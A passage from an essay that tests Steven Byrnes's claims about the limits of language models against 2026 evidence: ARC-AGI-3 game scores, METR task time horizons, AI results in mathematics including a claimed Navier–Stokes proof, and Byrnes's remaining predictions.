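Results from 2026 test some of this. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a best score of 0.50% for the leading models at the March release. By July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%, according to the foundation's page *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

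In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the games) and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the prompt. The standard score is the fairer comparison with other models.

These scores are strong evidence against the idea that a language model can't learn rules it has never seen. The difference between Astra's two scores also suggests that managing notes better can matter a great deal, as defenders of in-context learning had argued. But the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% came from replacing one model with another, so most of the improvement between March and September happened in training. Developers can also make similar practice games and use rewards to train models on them.

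Byrnes can accept all of this because he never denied that a model could learn something simple from its prompt. He said that future language models might well match what a group of human geniuses could learn in one minute. A short game has a few rules and ends before the player needs to build new concepts on top of each other. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore a good test of whether a frozen model can explore and adapt, but a weak test of the linear algebra prediction.

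### Longer tasks

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes, although a later correction lowered some recent figures by up to 20%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring time horizons longer than that.

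One commenter noted that an employee usually learns something during 16 hours of work on an unfamiliar project, and argued that Byrnes's reasoning would have led him, ten years earlier, to rule out models completing eight-hour tasks as well. Byrnes answered that the models don't have to learn anything for these tasks. He thought a person who had read code day and night for a hundred years, covering roughly the amount in one public training dataset, could complete an eight-hour programming task by combining familiar methods.

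That may be true, but it makes the prediction hard to test. If Byrnes can explain every success by saying that the task was close enough to the training data, no result on ordinary software could count against him. Longer tasks would be more informative. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the time horizon has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in seven doublings, or by about July 2028. If Byrnes is right, progress should slow well before then on projects that require developing new concepts, even if it continues on other projects.

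### New mathematics

Mathematics is a better test, because experts can judge whether a result is new. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians set AI systems a challenge called First Proof. According to Columbia News' *Could AI Supplant a Mathematician?* (2026), they devised ten problems and kept their own solutions off the internet, so that no model could have trained on them. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the systems had a week and solved some of the problems, with varying amounts of human help.

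Mathematicians have since noticed signs of originality in language models. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that the models made surprising connections between subfields in work on problem 1196 in a list left by Paul Erdős. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told him that a year earlier people had thought language models might never go beyond their training data. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) calls the recent results stunning, including OpenAI's disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture about distances between points, but still rates the models far below experienced academic mathematicians.

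The largest claim came on 8 September. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that smooth solutions to the equations for fluid motion can break down in a finite time, forming a singularity. The question had been open for about 90 years. OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 10,000 agents found the singularity under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

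They had important human work to build on. Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a possible approach over the previous few years. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster claimed that OpenAI sent its prompt only after information about his group's work reached the company. OpenAI had not responded when the article appeared. If the main idea came from people, the proof is less impressive as an invention, though it may still be a great technical achievement.

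The project took 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems in 88 hours*. If all the agents ran the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work, or about 100 years for one agent. Byrnes also imagined a century in his sealed data centre, but there each discovery could depend on the ones before it. Ten thousand agents working in parallel for less than four days had far less time to build on one another's ideas.

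Byrnes has said that a language model might come up with an important new concept if existing knowledge had brought it close to one. He doubts that a model could then spend months building a field on that concept while holding it only in its prompt. A single proof, however difficult, doesn't contradict that, but a series of results that relied on concepts the system had invented earlier would count strongly against it if nobody had updated the weights in between.

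Success in mathematics may also be a poor guide to success in other subjects. Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026), in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics*, point out that mathematical experiments are cheap, fast and digital, while laboratory scientists have to mix reagents and wait for cells to grow. TechSpot notes that proofs and programs give a clear pass or fail, which suits training by reward. The proof checker Lean can do much of the selection of correct ideas, because it rejects a faulty proof however confident the model is. Byrnes observes that people created mathematics without a proof checker.

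Developers also trained these models with rewards, so the results don't show how much pretraining contributed. Byrnes argues in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* that pretraining supplies most of the ability. The results also provide no evidence about critics.

### What Byrnes still predicts

Byrnes used to say that language models would plateau. In his early 2026 interview he withdrew the word because it implies that they would stop improving in every respect. He said that chess programs haven't plateaued, since they keep getting better at chess. He also admitted that, if forced to guess in advance, he would probably have underestimated what language models could do by then.

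He still expects language models to fall permanently short of the human brain in some respects, above all in building new ideas on other new ideas over long periods. He doubts that keeping good notes or training on their own discoveries would let them create new sciences in his sealed data centre. He thinks that would take a different kind of AI whose weights keep changing as it learns.

He is less sure about the near future. He told the interviewer he didn't know whether the remaining weaknesses of language models would soon disappear or were signs of a lasting limit. He also allows that someone might modify language models to learn without limit, though he thinks a new kind of system is more likely. If a modified language model succeeded, his prediction about today's models could still be true, but he would have been wrong about which research would lead to AGI.

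Byrnes suggested a smaller experiment that somebody could run now. A programmer would spend a year inventing a complicated and unusual programming language and keep all of it off the internet. Byrnes guessed that the programmer would then use the language better than Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, but said he was not completely sure.
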